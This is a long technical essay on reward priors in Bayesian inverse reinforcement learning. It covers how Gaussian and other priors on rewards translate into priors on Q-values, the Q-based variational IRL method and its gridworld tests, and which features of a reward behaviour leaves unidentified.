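If an agent walks round a loop of 100 states with γ = 0.99, the excess kurtosis of its Q-value is 0.013 times that of the prior on each reward. A Laplacian prior has an excess kurtosis of 3, so the Q-value's is only 0.04, and a Gaussian prior on the rewards would give almost the same prior on this Q-value. Adding up many rewards thus makes the shape of the reward prior matter less, but it is not a reason to prefer a Gaussian one.

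Suppose that the agent walks through ten states to a goal and stays there, collecting its reward at every step. With γ = 0.99, each state on the way has a weight of at most 1, while the goal has a weight of about 90. The goal's reward accounts for 99.9% of the prior variance of the Q-value, so the prior on the Q-value has almost exactly the same shape as the prior on that reward. With Laplacian priors, the Q-value's excess kurtosis is 2.99, compared with 1.6 at γ = 0.9. A discount factor closer to 1 therefore makes the prior on the Q-value less Gaussian here, although it brings the random return closer to normal in a process that keeps moving. If the researcher thinks that the goal is equally likely to give a reward of 0 or 10 per step, the prior on the Q-value has two narrow peaks about 900 apart.

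Ending the episode at the goal removes the large weight, but the goal can still contribute most of the variance if the researcher is much less sure of its reward. If the reward's standard deviation is 10 for the goal and 1 for each of the other states, the goal contributes about 90% of the variance.

Independence between the rewards also matters. Under a joint Student's t prior, every Q-value has tails as heavy as a single reward's, however many states there are. This is because all the rewards share the same unknown scale, and averaging can't remove it.

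Even when every Q-value is close to Gaussian, the differences between them may not be, and under Boltzmann rationality only the differences affect behaviour. Suppose two actions lead to different next states, with rewards r₁ and r₂, and both routes then join the same long path. The rewards on the shared path cancel in the difference between the two Q-values, leaving γ(r₁ − r₂). With Laplacian priors, that difference has an excess kurtosis of 1.5, no matter how many rewards each Q-value adds up.

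## Can rewards and optimal Q-values both be Gaussian?

Gaussian rewards always give Gaussian Q-values when the policy is fixed, even when each Q-value sums only a few rewards. They generally don't give Gaussian optimal Q-values, because the optimal policy depends on the rewards. A researcher who wants a Gaussian prior therefore has to choose whether to put it on rewards or on optimal Q-values.

### With a fixed policy

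As the previous section showed, a fixed policy makes each Q-value a weighted sum of rewards. If R lists the rewards for every action in every state, and P̄ contains the probabilities of moving from one state–action pair to the next under the policy, then

Q = M R, where M = (I − γP̄)⁻¹

If R is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then Q is Gaussian with mean Mμ and covariance MΣMᵀ.

The Q-values are correlated even if the rewards are independent. Suppose there is one action per state, state 1 leads to state 2, and the agent then stays in state 2 forever. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values are r₁ + 9r₂ and 10r₂. If the rewards are independent with variance 1, the Q-values have variances of 82 and 100 and a correlation of 0.99.

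The Gaussian-process method of Engel and colleagues depends on this linearity. As *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) describes it, the method treats each observed reward as Q(z) − γQ(z′) plus noise, where z and z′ are successive state–action pairs. That expression contains no maximum, so a Gaussian prior on Q and Gaussian noise give a Gaussian posterior.

Linearity also helps with planning when rewards are uncertain. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) describes Delage and Mannor's problem of finding the policy with the highest return guaranteed with, say, 95% probability. Under a Gaussian prior on rewards, that guaranteed return is the policy's mean return minus 1.64 standard deviations, so finding the best policy is a second-order cone programme, which standard software solves efficiently. The problem is NP-hard for general priors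 (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2016, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*). The Gaussian isn't the only prior with this computational advantage, since Ruan and colleagues also obtain tractable problems from elliptical distributions, which include the joint Student's t.

### What the maximum does

An optimal Q-value depends on the value of the next state, which is the largest of that state's Q-values. The maximum of several independent Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. The larger of two independent N(0, 1) variables has a mean of 0.56, a variance of 0.68 and a skewness of 0.14, and the largest of five has a mean of 1.16 and a variance of 0.45. *Assumed Density Filtering Q-learning* (Jeong, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the exact density of the maximum for any number of independent Gaussians, and names the maximum as a reason why conjugate priors on Q-values are hard to find.

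The departure from a Gaussian can be tiny. Suppose all rewards are independent N(0, 1), and an action leads to a state with two actions, each of which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the first action's optimal Q-value has a skewness of only 0.03.

The skew can also be large. Suppose an agent in a single state can either stay, for a reward of r₁ each time, or quit, for a final reward of r₂, with a discount factor of 0.9. If staying is better, its optimal Q-value is 10r₁. If quitting is better, the Q-value of staying once more is r₁ + 0.9r₂. The agent keeps collecting a good reward for staying, so it counts ten times, while a bad one counts only once. With independent N(0, 1) rewards, the Q-value of staying has a mean of 3.6 and a skewness of 1.45, compared with 1.14 for a Gumbel distribution. This case isn't unusual, since many gridworlds let the agent stay where it is.

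### A prior made of Gaussian pieces

In their 2024 paper, Bajgar and colleagues give the formula that turns a prior density on rewards, p_R, into one on optimal Q-values:

p_Q(Q) = p_R((I − γP̄) Q) × det(I − γP̄)

P̄ now describes the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The determinant is the correction factor for the change of variables.

P̄ is constant as long as the greedy policy stays the same, so if p_R is Gaussian, p_Q follows a Gaussian density there, with the covariance given above for a fixed policy. When the best action in some state changes, p_Q follows a different Gaussian density. With nine states and five actions in each, there are 5⁹ greedy policies, so the prior on Q-values has almost two million pieces.

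*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) describes the same structure in terms of rewards. It divides the space of reward functions into flat-sided regions, one for each policy that can be optimal. A single Gaussian prior on rewards covers all these regions, but converting the rewards to Q-values stretches each region differently.

The density can jump where the pieces meet. In the stay-or-quit example, the determinant is 0.1 where staying is better and 1 where quitting is better, so the density changes tenfold where the two Q-values are equal. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples, but in this example leaving it out would raise the prior probability that staying is best from 1/2 to 10/11. This difference probably matters little once the demonstrations make the best policy clear.

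Could the pieces happen to form a single Gaussian for some clever choice of covariance? They can't, provided that every state–action pair has its own reward, the Gaussian prior has a positive density everywhere, and the agent can reach a state with at least two actions. The proof compares two greedy policies that differ only in that state:

1. Let A and A′ be the matrices I − γP̄ for the two policies. If rewards and Q-values were both Gaussian, the exponents of the two pieces would have to match, so the map A′A⁻¹ would have to preserve distances as measured by the reward prior's covariance.
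2. When the two actions have equal Q-values, both matrices give the same rewards. The map therefore leaves a whole flat boundary in reward space where it is.
3. Only two linear maps do both of these things. One changes nothing, and the other is a reflection across the boundary.
4. A reflection has a negative determinant, but A and A′ both have positive ones. The map must therefore change nothing, so A and A′ are equal.
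5. They can be equal only if no action ever leads to the state where the policies differ, which contradicts the assumption.

### A neutral prior on Q-values isn't neutral on rewards

Since the Boltzmann likelihood depends on Q-values, it may seem simpler to put the prior there. Suppose every optimal Q-value is independently N(0, 1), each state has two actions, and γ is 0.9. If an action always leads to one particular other state, its reward is

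R = Q − 0.9 × (the larger of the next state's two Q-values)

The mean of R is −0.9 × 0.56, or −0.51, so under the prior an ordinary step has an expected reward of about minus half a unit. The variance is 1 + 0.81 × 0.68, or 1.55. The skewness is only −0.03, so each reward on its own looks almost Gaussian.

An action that ends the episode has no next state, so its reward equals its Q-value and has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Under this prior, ending the episode therefore has a higher mean reward than an ordinary step. Giving every Q-value a mean of 5.08 would raise the mean reward of ordinary steps to zero, but it would also raise the mean reward for ending the episode to 5.08.

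The rewards aren't independent either. If two actions lead to the same next state, their rewards both depend on the maximum Q-value in that state and have a correlation of 0.36. Rewards on successive steps of a path have a correlation of −0.29. They have to offset each other, or Q-values that sum many rewards would vary more than the prior allows.

The downward shift doesn't depend on these numbers. Ross (2003) notes in *Useful Bounds on the Expected Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* that, by Jensen's inequality, the expected maximum is at least the largest of the expected values. With zero-mean Q-values, the average reward of an ordinary step is therefore never positive. The shift grows with the number of actions, and with five it is −1.05.

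### Clark's approximation

An algorithm that works with Gaussian Q-values needs some way of handling the maximum. The usual one comes from Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*. For two jointly Gaussian variables A and B, the mean and variance of the maximum have exact formulas. Let a be the standard deviation of A − B, and let α = (μ_A − μ_B)/a. Then

mean of the maximum = μ_A Φ(α) + μ_B Φ(−α) + a φ(α)

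where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of N(0, 1). For two independent N(0, 1) variables, a is √2 and α is 0, which gives 0.56 as before.

For more than two variables, the method approximates the maximum of the first two as a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance, then takes the maximum of that Gaussian and the third variable, and so on. With three independent N(0, 1) variables, this gives a mean of 0.848 and a variance of 0.547. The exact values are 0.846 and 0.559.

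The order in which the method processes the variables can affect the result. Ross tried five orderings on 144 correlated variables and found that the best one depended on the problem. Accuracy mostly fell as the correlations rose. *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (2026) applies the method to maps of uneven ground, where reordering typically changed the mean by less than 0.1% and the standard deviation by less than 0.35%. Ordering probably matters little in most IRL problems, because they have only a handful of actions per state.

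Inferring variables from their maximum is harder. Hennig (2009), in *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, starts with Gaussian beliefs about two variables and then adds noisy information about the larger one. The updated beliefs can have two peaks, because either variable could be the larger. A Gaussian can match the mean and variance of such a distribution but not its shape.

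### Q-based variational IRL

The 2026 method of Bajgar and colleagues, Q-based variational IRL, combines a Gaussian prior on rewards with a Gaussian variational family for optimal Q-values. Training repeats four steps:

1. A neural network gives each state–action pair a mean and standard deviation for its optimal Q-value, and a short list of numbers called an embedding. Pairs with similar embeddings get highly correlated Q-values. (In small problems, a table of means and covariances can replace the network.)
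2. The algorithm estimates how probable the expert's choices are, averaging over the uncertainty in the Q-values. This average has no exact formula, so it uses an approximation that shrinks each difference in mean Q-values according to how uncertain the difference is. With β = 1, a known difference of 1 gives the better action a probability of 0.73. If the difference has a variance of 2, the probability falls to 0.69.
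3. The Bellman equation converts the Q-values into rewards. Clark's approximation replaces each next state's value with a Gaussian, so every reward becomes a weighted sum of Gaussians and is Gaussian too.
4. The algorithm adjusts the network to make the expert's choices more probable, minus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for moving the rewards away from their prior.

The third step's assumption can't be exactly true, but it may be nearly true after conditioning on the demonstrations. If one action's mean Q-value exceeds another's by three standard deviations of their difference, the mean of the maximum exceeds the larger mean by only 0.0004 of those standard deviations. The maximum is then almost the same as the better action's Q-value, so the conflict is negligible. It remains in states where the best action is still unclear, which are often states that the expert never visited.

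Bajgar and colleagues also tried a simpler replacement for the maximum, the Q-value of the action with the highest mean. In a gridworld of nine squares, this caused errors in only two, where the best next action was uncertain. In those squares, it underestimated the value of the next state and so overestimated the reward.

In large problems, the algorithm computes the penalty on small batches of data and multiplies it by an adjustable weight. The strength of the prior then depends on that weight as well as on the prior's variance, so the result no longer follows from Bayes' rule alone.

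### The test on 100 gridworlds

The main test of accuracy used 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares. In each, the algorithm received five demonstrations of at most five steps from an expert with β = 2. The test compared the algorithm and a competitor, Chan and van der Schaar's variational method AVRIL, against 5,000 samples from the true posterior, drawn with ValueWalk, the group's 2024 algorithm.

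| Measure | ValueWalk | Q-based variational IRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Wasserstein distance from ValueWalk's rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Return of the learned policy (random = 0, best = 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

(The Wasserstein distance is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.)

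Q-based variational IRL approximates the posterior much better than AVRIL does. But both methods use a Gaussian prior and a Gaussian approximation for rewards, so comparing them doesn't test whether Gaussians are a good choice. Bajgar and colleagues attribute AVRIL's overconfidence to using a single estimate for each Q-value, which leaves out the uncertainty about the best policy. AVRIL is also very sensitive to a setting that controls how tightly it ties rewards to Q-values. In the nine-square gridworld, setting it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior, while 0.5 removed almost all the uncertainty.

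The test doesn't support the prior either. The algorithm's prior was the same Gaussian that generated the true rewards, with a mean of −1 and, judging by the reported densities, a standard deviation of 3. An algorithm that ignored the demonstrations and returned this prior would also have covered the true reward about 90% of the time. Its average log density would have been about −2.52, only slightly worse than the −2.43 of the true posterior. The returns are better evidence that the method learned something from the demonstrations.

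The prior didn't match the gridworlds perfectly. After drawing the rewards, Bajgar and colleagues made each square terminal with probability 0.1, and then made the top tenth by reward terminal as well. Roughly half of the terminal squares were therefore in that top tenth. The rewards of those squares averaged about 4, but the prior gave them a mean of −1, like every other square. The prior still had the correct bell shape, scale and independence for the original draws by construction. The experiment is therefore a good test of the approximation, but it can't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

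The tests on larger problems have no true posterior to compare with. In the video game Pong, the method scored 19.7, against 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that doesn't estimate uncertainty. In Space Invaders, it scored 701 against IQ-Learn's 740. When the algorithm could choose where to ask for the next demonstration, it nearly matched ValueWalk in gridworlds, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. These results suggest that the uncertainty estimates are useful, but a different prior might have done as well.

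### Wrong values of β

Bajgar and colleagues also tested what happens when the algorithm assumes the wrong β. They chose four values of β that produced experts ranging from random to optimal, and trained the algorithm with every combination of true and assumed value. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and measured how far the learned probability of the best action was from the expert's.

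With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed the expert was less reliable than the real one. With more demonstrations, getting the expert's reliability right mattered more, though a slight underestimate still seemed safer than an overestimate.

A likely reason is that only the product of β and the rewards' scale affects behaviour, so lowering β has the same effect on predictions as narrowing the prior. A narrower prior makes the predictions less confident when there is little evidence. But an algorithm with the right prior and exact inference shouldn't do better on average with a wrong β, at least under a measure that gives the true probabilities the best expected score. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the approximations or from the measure, which can let errors in opposite directions cancel.

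### Skewed posteriors and the case for a Gaussian

Many of the skewed reward posteriors in the nine-square gridworld had a long tail towards negative values. One would expect this when an expert avoids a square, since the choice shows that the square's reward can't be very high but gives little information about how low it is. The method's Gaussians still roughly matched the posteriors' means and variances.

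In their 2024 paper, however, Bajgar and colleagues had concluded that a Gaussian approximation could not capture the posterior in a similar gridworld, also with a Gaussian prior. The posterior for the square with the obstacle was strongly skewed, and some pairs of rewards had a joint posterior with a sharp edge, where the demonstrations almost ruled out one side.

A Gaussian prior doesn't guarantee a nearly Gaussian posterior, and how close the posterior comes depends on the data and on the width of the prior. Learning from stated preferences, which has a similar likelihood, provides another example. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) starts from a Gaussian process and computes the exact posterior for a function that explains someone's preferences. That posterior is strongly skewed, and two standard Gaussian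 approximations fit it badly. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains that, for choices with Gaussian errors, the exact posterior belongs to a known family called skew Gaussians.

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) make a modest case for the Gaussian. They argue that variational inference needs some family of distributions and that the Gaussian is "a natural starting point". They suggest that transforming the Gaussian could add skew or heavier tails, and they reserve other families for cases where the prior and posterior are clearly not Gaussian. A maze with a few valuable goals and many neutral squares would be such a case, but none of their accuracy tests used a prior of that kind.

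## How much of the answer does the prior decide?

Every reward function implies a policy, so a prior on rewards is also a prediction about how the expert will behave. Enough demonstrations will correct most of that prediction. But behaviour carries no information about some features of the reward, and for those the prior determines the answer however many demonstrations there are.

### Scale and how decisive the expert is

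In the two-action example, suppose the rewards of A and B are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let d be their difference. The expert takes one action more than 95% of the time if β|d| is greater than ln 19, or about 2.94. Since βd has standard deviation √2 βσ, the prior probability of such a one-sided policy depends only on the product βσ.

| βσ | One action over 95% of the time | Split between 40–60 and 60–40 |
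|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 23% |
| 1.3 | 11% | 17% |
| 5 | 68% | 5% |

A prior that made every value of P(A) equally likely would give 10% and 20%, so a βσ of about 1.3 comes close to it. A researcher who fixes β at 1 and sets σ to 5, hoping to be noncommittal, has in fact assumed that the expert is probably very decisive. (Simulating policies from the prior exposes this quickly, and a later section takes up such checks.)

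The effect is larger in longer problems. Suppose each action leads to its own state, where the agent stays and collects that state's reward forever. At γ = 0.9, the two Q-values differ by 9 times the difference in rewards. With βσ = 1, the chance of a one-sided policy is then 82% instead of 4%.

Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the rewards, so no amount of data can separate the two. Raising β from 1 to 2 while keeping the N(0, 1) prior on rewards therefore widens the prior on the product. If a person chooses A eight times out of ten, this change raises the model's estimated probability of A from 75% to 78%.

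Giving β its own prior, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis do, changes the form of the prior on β times the rewards as well as its scale. An uncertain β acts like an unknown variance, so the products are neither Gaussian nor independent, even if the prior on rewards is Gaussian and independent.

### Independence and the number of options

Suppose one passage leads to a single end state and another leads to a junction with three. All four end states are equally far away, and only they give rewards. If the four rewards have independent priors with the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best one, so the second passage is optimal with probability 3/4. This is true whether the distribution is Gaussian, Laplacian or Cauchy, and however wide it is.

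Turner and colleagues proved far more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In environments with suitable symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to states. They proved this by permuting rewards among states. The 3/4 figure also requires only that the prior stay the same when states are swapped, so it wouldn't change if every pair of the four rewards had the same correlation.

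The probability does change if we believe that the three ends at the junction resemble each other. If their rewards are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5 among themselves and none with the fourth, the probability falls to 67%. If the three rewards are always equal, it is 50%. A researcher who divides one room into three states and gives each an independent reward therefore makes the room more likely to be preferred under the prior, just as painting half the buses blue raised the predicted share of people taking the bus.

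This also affects how much we learn from a demonstration. With N(0, 1) priors and an expert who always acts optimally, seeing the expert choose the single end raises that end's expected reward from 0 to 1.03. Seeing the expert take the other passage lowers it only to −0.34, because the prior already made that choice likely.

### A prior that treats policies equally

The usual uniform prior lets each reward vary between −1 and 1. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli call it the most popular reward prior and prove that it is biased: it makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal. Their example has two states with two actions each. In the first state, one action stays there and the other moves to the second state, where both actions stay. This gives four deterministic policies, so an unbiased prior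 would give each a 1/4 probability of being optimal.

As γ approaches 1, only the reward that the agent ends up collecting forever matters. There are three candidates, as in the larger example of the junction with three ends, with one in the first state and two in the second. The two policies that stay in the first state are optimal with probability 1/6 each, and the two that move are optimal with probability 1/3 each. The calculation uses only the order of three independent rewards, so the result carries over to independent Gaussians.

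The bias depends on the environment. Lazzati and Metelli show that if the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, the uniform prior gives all deterministic policies equal weight on average. For Boltzmann experts, the bias remains even after this averaging.

Their replacement is also a uniform prior, but over a different set of reward functions, defined by limits on the optimal values and advantages. (A state's value is its largest Q-value, and an action's advantage is its Q-value minus the state's value.) A Boltzmann expert's behaviour determines the advantages but does not constrain the values. Using the same limits on the values for every policy therefore gives each policy the same volume of compatible rewards, provided that no action's probability is too close to zero. For a perfectly optimal expert, the limits on the values have to vary between policies to cancel the determinant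 that appeared when converting rewards to Q-values.

With this prior, the average of the rewards that fit the expert's policy has a simple formula. For a Boltzmann expert, up to shifting and rescaling, it is

ln(π(a | s) / the probability of the likeliest action in s)

If an expert picks A 80% of the time, the reward is 0 for A and −1.39 for B. The average reward is 1 for the action an optimal expert takes in a visited state and 0 for the alternatives.

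These rewards mostly encode the expert's observed behaviour. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, Lazzati and Metelli transferred the learned reward to a new environment where the arrow actions worked in reverse. The resulting policies favoured the expert's actions in the squares where the expert had taken them, even though those actions now led the opposite way. This makes sense if the expert valued the actions themselves, but not if the expert was trying to get somewhere. A prior that is neutral about policies can still favour one of these explanations over the other.

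Lazzati and Metelli also prove that their priors can favour some policies in environments other than the one they were built for. The priors depend on the transition probabilities, so they would be strange as beliefs about what someone wants. Lazzati and Metelli describe them as a mathematical tool and don't defend them as beliefs.

They don't get rid of the problem of scale either. In the two-action example, the replacement makes d uniform between −C and C, where C is the limit on advantages. If β × C is 10, 71% of policies take one action more than 95% of the time, even more than under the Gaussian with a βσ of 5.

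### What behaviour can't reveal

An unidentified direction is a change to the reward function that leaves the probability of all observable behaviour unchanged. Adding the same amount to every reward is one, in a discounted problem that never ends. Potential shaping is a much larger family. Give each state s a number Φ(s), with zero for terminal states, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

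The added terms cancel along any run, except for the −Φ of the first state. Every Q-value in a state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the differences between actions stay the same. In the earlier example, with 900 on entering a state and −1,000 on leaving it, Φ is 1,000 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. It also proves that if nothing more is known about the decision process, no other transformation is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged, apart from multiplying rewards by a positive number.

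IRL usually assumes known dynamics and a noisy expert, which allows a sharper answer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive it for the maximum causal entropy model. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any function v of the state. Exactly one reward function produces that policy with v as its soft values:

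R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected value of v(s′))

The policy fixes the first term but does not constrain v. Counting dimensions gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. In a gridworld with 64 non-terminal squares and five actions, that leaves 64 of 320 dimensions unidentified.

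Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that Boltzmann rationality with optimal Q-values leaves exactly the same ambiguity. If the reward may also depend on the next state, the ambiguity grows, because only the average over next states affects behaviour. The expert's behaviour doesn't constrain rewards in states the expert can't reach. A perfectly optimal expert reveals less than a Boltzmann expert, whose mistakes show how much better one action is than another.

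Many studies let the reward depend only on the state. This rules out most shaping, which would make the reward depend on where each action leads, so the restriction removes much of the ambiguity that a reader might think the prior removes. Some ambiguity can remain. On a chessboard where the agent has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, adding 9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 10 from that of every white one doesn't change behaviour at γ = 0.9, because the 9 and the discounted 10 cancel. They no longer always cancel if the agent can also stay where it is.

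A deadline can also help identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Kim, Garg and others, studies which decision processes allow the reward to be identified. Cao and colleagues restate and extend its result for experts who have a fixed number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time. Suppose the environment is deterministic, and the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps. If the final reward is known, a deadline of d + 1 steps or more is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The future matters less as the deadline approaches, and the resulting changes in the expert's choices make it possible to separate immediate rewards from later ones.

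### The sum and the difference

The two-action example has one unidentified direction, the sum s = r(A) + r(B). With independent N(0, 1) priors on the rewards, s and the difference d = r(A) − r(B) are independent, and each has variance 2. The choices depend only on d, so s keeps its variance of 2 however many choices the researcher sees. Each reward is half of s plus or minus half of d, so its variance falls from 1 towards a limit of 0.5 as the researcher sees more choices.

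Something similar holds in larger problems. By the formula of Cao and colleagues, the reward functions that fit a given policy form a flat set parallel to the shaping directions. Suppose every state–action pair has its own reward, with independent Gaussian priors of equal variance. Then the part of the reward along the shaping directions is independent of the part perpendicular to them. Behaviour depends only on the perpendicular part, so observing it leaves the variance along the shaping directions unchanged. However much data there is, the average variance of a reward therefore can't fall below 1/k of its prior value, where k is the number of actions. If the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean approaches the reward function with the smallest sum of squares that reproduces the expert's policy as the data grow.

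Under a Laplacian prior, unlike a Gaussian one, the difference d between the two rewards affects the variance of their sum s. The prior density depends on |r(A)| + |r(B)|, which equals the larger of |s| and |d|. Given d, the density of the sum is therefore flat between −|d| and |d| and falls off exponentially outside. If each reward has variance 1, learning that the two actions are equally good reduces the variance of the sum from 2 to 1, while learning that they differ by 4 increases it to 7.9. The choices still give no direct evidence about the sum, but under this prior a larger difference makes a sum far from zero more likely.

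With a skewed prior, learning the difference d between two rewards also changes their expected sum. If rewards are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the expected sum given d is |d| + 1, so a difference of 4 raises it from 2 to 5.

Bernstein's theorem, the 45-degree version of Herschel–Maxwell mentioned earlier, shows that only the Gaussian avoids this. If two quantities are independent, and their sum and difference are also independent, then both quantities are Gaussian with the same variance. The proof is short when the densities are smooth and positive. Independence of the rewards means that the log density has the form L₁(r(A)) + L₂(r(B)), and independence of the sum and difference means that it also has the form G(s) + H(d). Differentiating once with respect to s and once with respect to d removes G and H and leaves

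L₁″(r(A)) = L₂″(r(B))

The two rewards can vary separately, so both sides must equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, which makes it Gaussian. (The theorem itself doesn't need the smoothness.)

Among independent priors, the Gaussian is the only one under which learning how much better A is than B never changes beliefs about the sum of their rewards. This is probably the Gaussian's most interesting distinction in IRL, but it is less clear whether it is a merit. Someone who discovers that one option is enormously better than another might reasonably conclude that the stakes are high, and become less sure that either reward is close to zero. A Gaussian with a fixed variance doesn't allow that inference, but treating the variance as unknown, as Jaynes recommends for noise, does.

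The property also needs equal variances. If r(A) has variance 1 and r(B) has variance 4, the sum and difference are correlated, and each unit increase in r(A) − r(B) lowers the expected sum by 0.6.

### What fades and what doesn't

Econometricians call a model partially identified when even unlimited data would leave several parameter values possible. Bayes' rule then splits the posterior into two factors:

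p(s, d | D) = p(d | D) × p(s | d)

The data D appear only in the factor for d, the identified quantity. The other factor, the distribution of the unidentified quantity given d, comes from the prior. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, explains that data can therefore change beliefs about an unidentified quantity only if the prior links it to an identified one. The Laplacian prior links the two quantities here, but the Gaussian prior with equal variances doesn't.

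Moon and Schorfheide (2012) show in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that, in large samples, Bayesian intervals end up inside the range of values that the data allow, while frequentist confidence intervals have to cover all of that range. In the two-action example, suppose β is 1, both rewards lie between −5 and 5, and d is known to be 1.39 from unlimited choices. The reward of A could then be anything from −3.61 to 5. With N(0, 1) priors on both rewards, the 90% interval for A's reward runs from −0.47 to 1.86. All of the extra precision comes from the prior, but a reader who sees only the interval and the huge dataset could easily attribute it to the data.

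In identified directions, the prior's influence does fade with more data, and it fades faster when the expert is more random. At β = 1, n choices add about n × P(A) × P(B) to the precision of d, and the N(0, 1) priors contribute 1/2. With P(A) at 0.8, the prior supplies 24% of the total precision after ten choices and 3% after a hundred. In the original example, it shrank the estimates by similar amounts, 22% and 3%. But if the expert picks A 99.9% of the time, the prior still supplies 83% after a hundred choices and 33% after a thousand. A nearly perfect expert's choices make it obvious which action is better, but the estimated size of the difference still depends largely on the prior.

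Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, run into the same difficulty in a different setting. Their demonstrator is an algorithm that is still learning which of several slot machines, or arms, pays best. An observer sees which arms it picks but not the payoffs, and tries to recover its current estimates of the gaps between arms. In their main model, the probability of picking arm a is

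v((μ_a − κ) / σ_a)

where μ_a and σ_a are the mean and standard deviation of the demonstrator's belief about that arm, v is a known increasing curve, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer inverts v and multiplies by σ_a, which gives μ_a − κ. Subtracting one arm's result from another's removes κ, so the observer recovers the gaps but not the overall level. Once the demonstrator settles on one arm, the other probabilities are close to zero and small errors in them become large errors in the gaps.

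The method needs the demonstrator's prior variance to compute σ_a. Petriconi and colleagues tested wrong values in simulations with four arms and 2,000 rounds, multiplying the assumed variance of one arm by 0.25, 0.5, 2 or 4. The errors were largest early on and generally shrank as the demonstrator learned. They were also largest when the wrong variance belonged to the best arm, which enters every comparison.

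The assumed prior variance has less effect on the posterior variance as pulls accumulate. With payoff noise of variance 1 and a true prior variance of 1, the demonstrator's posterior variance for an arm is 0.5 after one pull, while an observer who assumes a prior variance of 4 computes 0.8. After a hundred pulls, the two values are 0.0099 and 0.0100.

This is only partly encouraging about scale. The Gaussian prior here is the demonstrator's prior on payoffs, and its influence fades because the demonstrator sees a payoff at every pull. If the demonstrator abandons an arm after two pulls, the prior variance continues to matter for that arm. The simulations also gave the observer the exact choice probabilities, which a researcher would have to estimate.

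### When the environment changes

The unidentified directions matter when the reward has to work in a different environment, but not for predicting or imitating the expert in the original one, because they don't affect behaviour there.

Suppose unlimited choices between A and B have shown that d is 1.39 at β = 1. A new environment then adds a third action, doing nothing, with a reward known to be 0. Whether A is better than doing nothing depends on the level of the rewards, and the choices between A and B gave no direct information about that level.

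| Prior on r(A) and r(B) | What changed | Chance that A beats doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1 | nothing | 84% |
| Independent Laplacian, mean 0, variance 1 | shape | 83% |
| Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1, correlation 0.5 | independence | 79% |
| Independent Gaussian, mean 0, variance 4 | scale | 69% |
| Independent Gaussian, mean −1, variance 1 | mean | 33% |

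More demonstrations in the old environment would not change any of the five numbers. The prior mean, which researchers seldom discuss, has the largest effect, and the bell shape has almost none. Shape matters more when the difference d is large. If d is 4, the chance that A is worse than doing nothing is 0.2% under the Gaussian and 7.5% under the Laplacian.

Rewards that depend on the next state create another problem. Suppose an action leads to a win or a loss with equal probability. Behaviour reveals at most the average of the two rewards. If the odds change to 90–10, the new average could take any value. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds for every state and action whose transition probabilities change. For any value one picks, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives that state and action that expected reward in the new environment. With independent N(0,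 1) priors on the two rewards in the example, the new average has a standard deviation of 0.57 once the old average is known. That is precise enough to use, but the precision comes from the prior rather than the behaviour.

Observing the expert under different conditions reduces the ambiguity in the reward better than improving the prior does. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two experts with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities usually identifies that reward up to a constant. Because an impatient expert gives less weight to the future than a patient one, comparing them separates immediate rewards from later ones. The two environments must differ in the right way. If they are nearly alike, the equations for v are almost degenerate, and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

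Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a method for choosing environments. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known β. For each available environment, they measure how much the expert's policy would change if the weights moved in a given direction. If the policy would not change, no number of demonstrations in that environment can help determine the weights along that direction.

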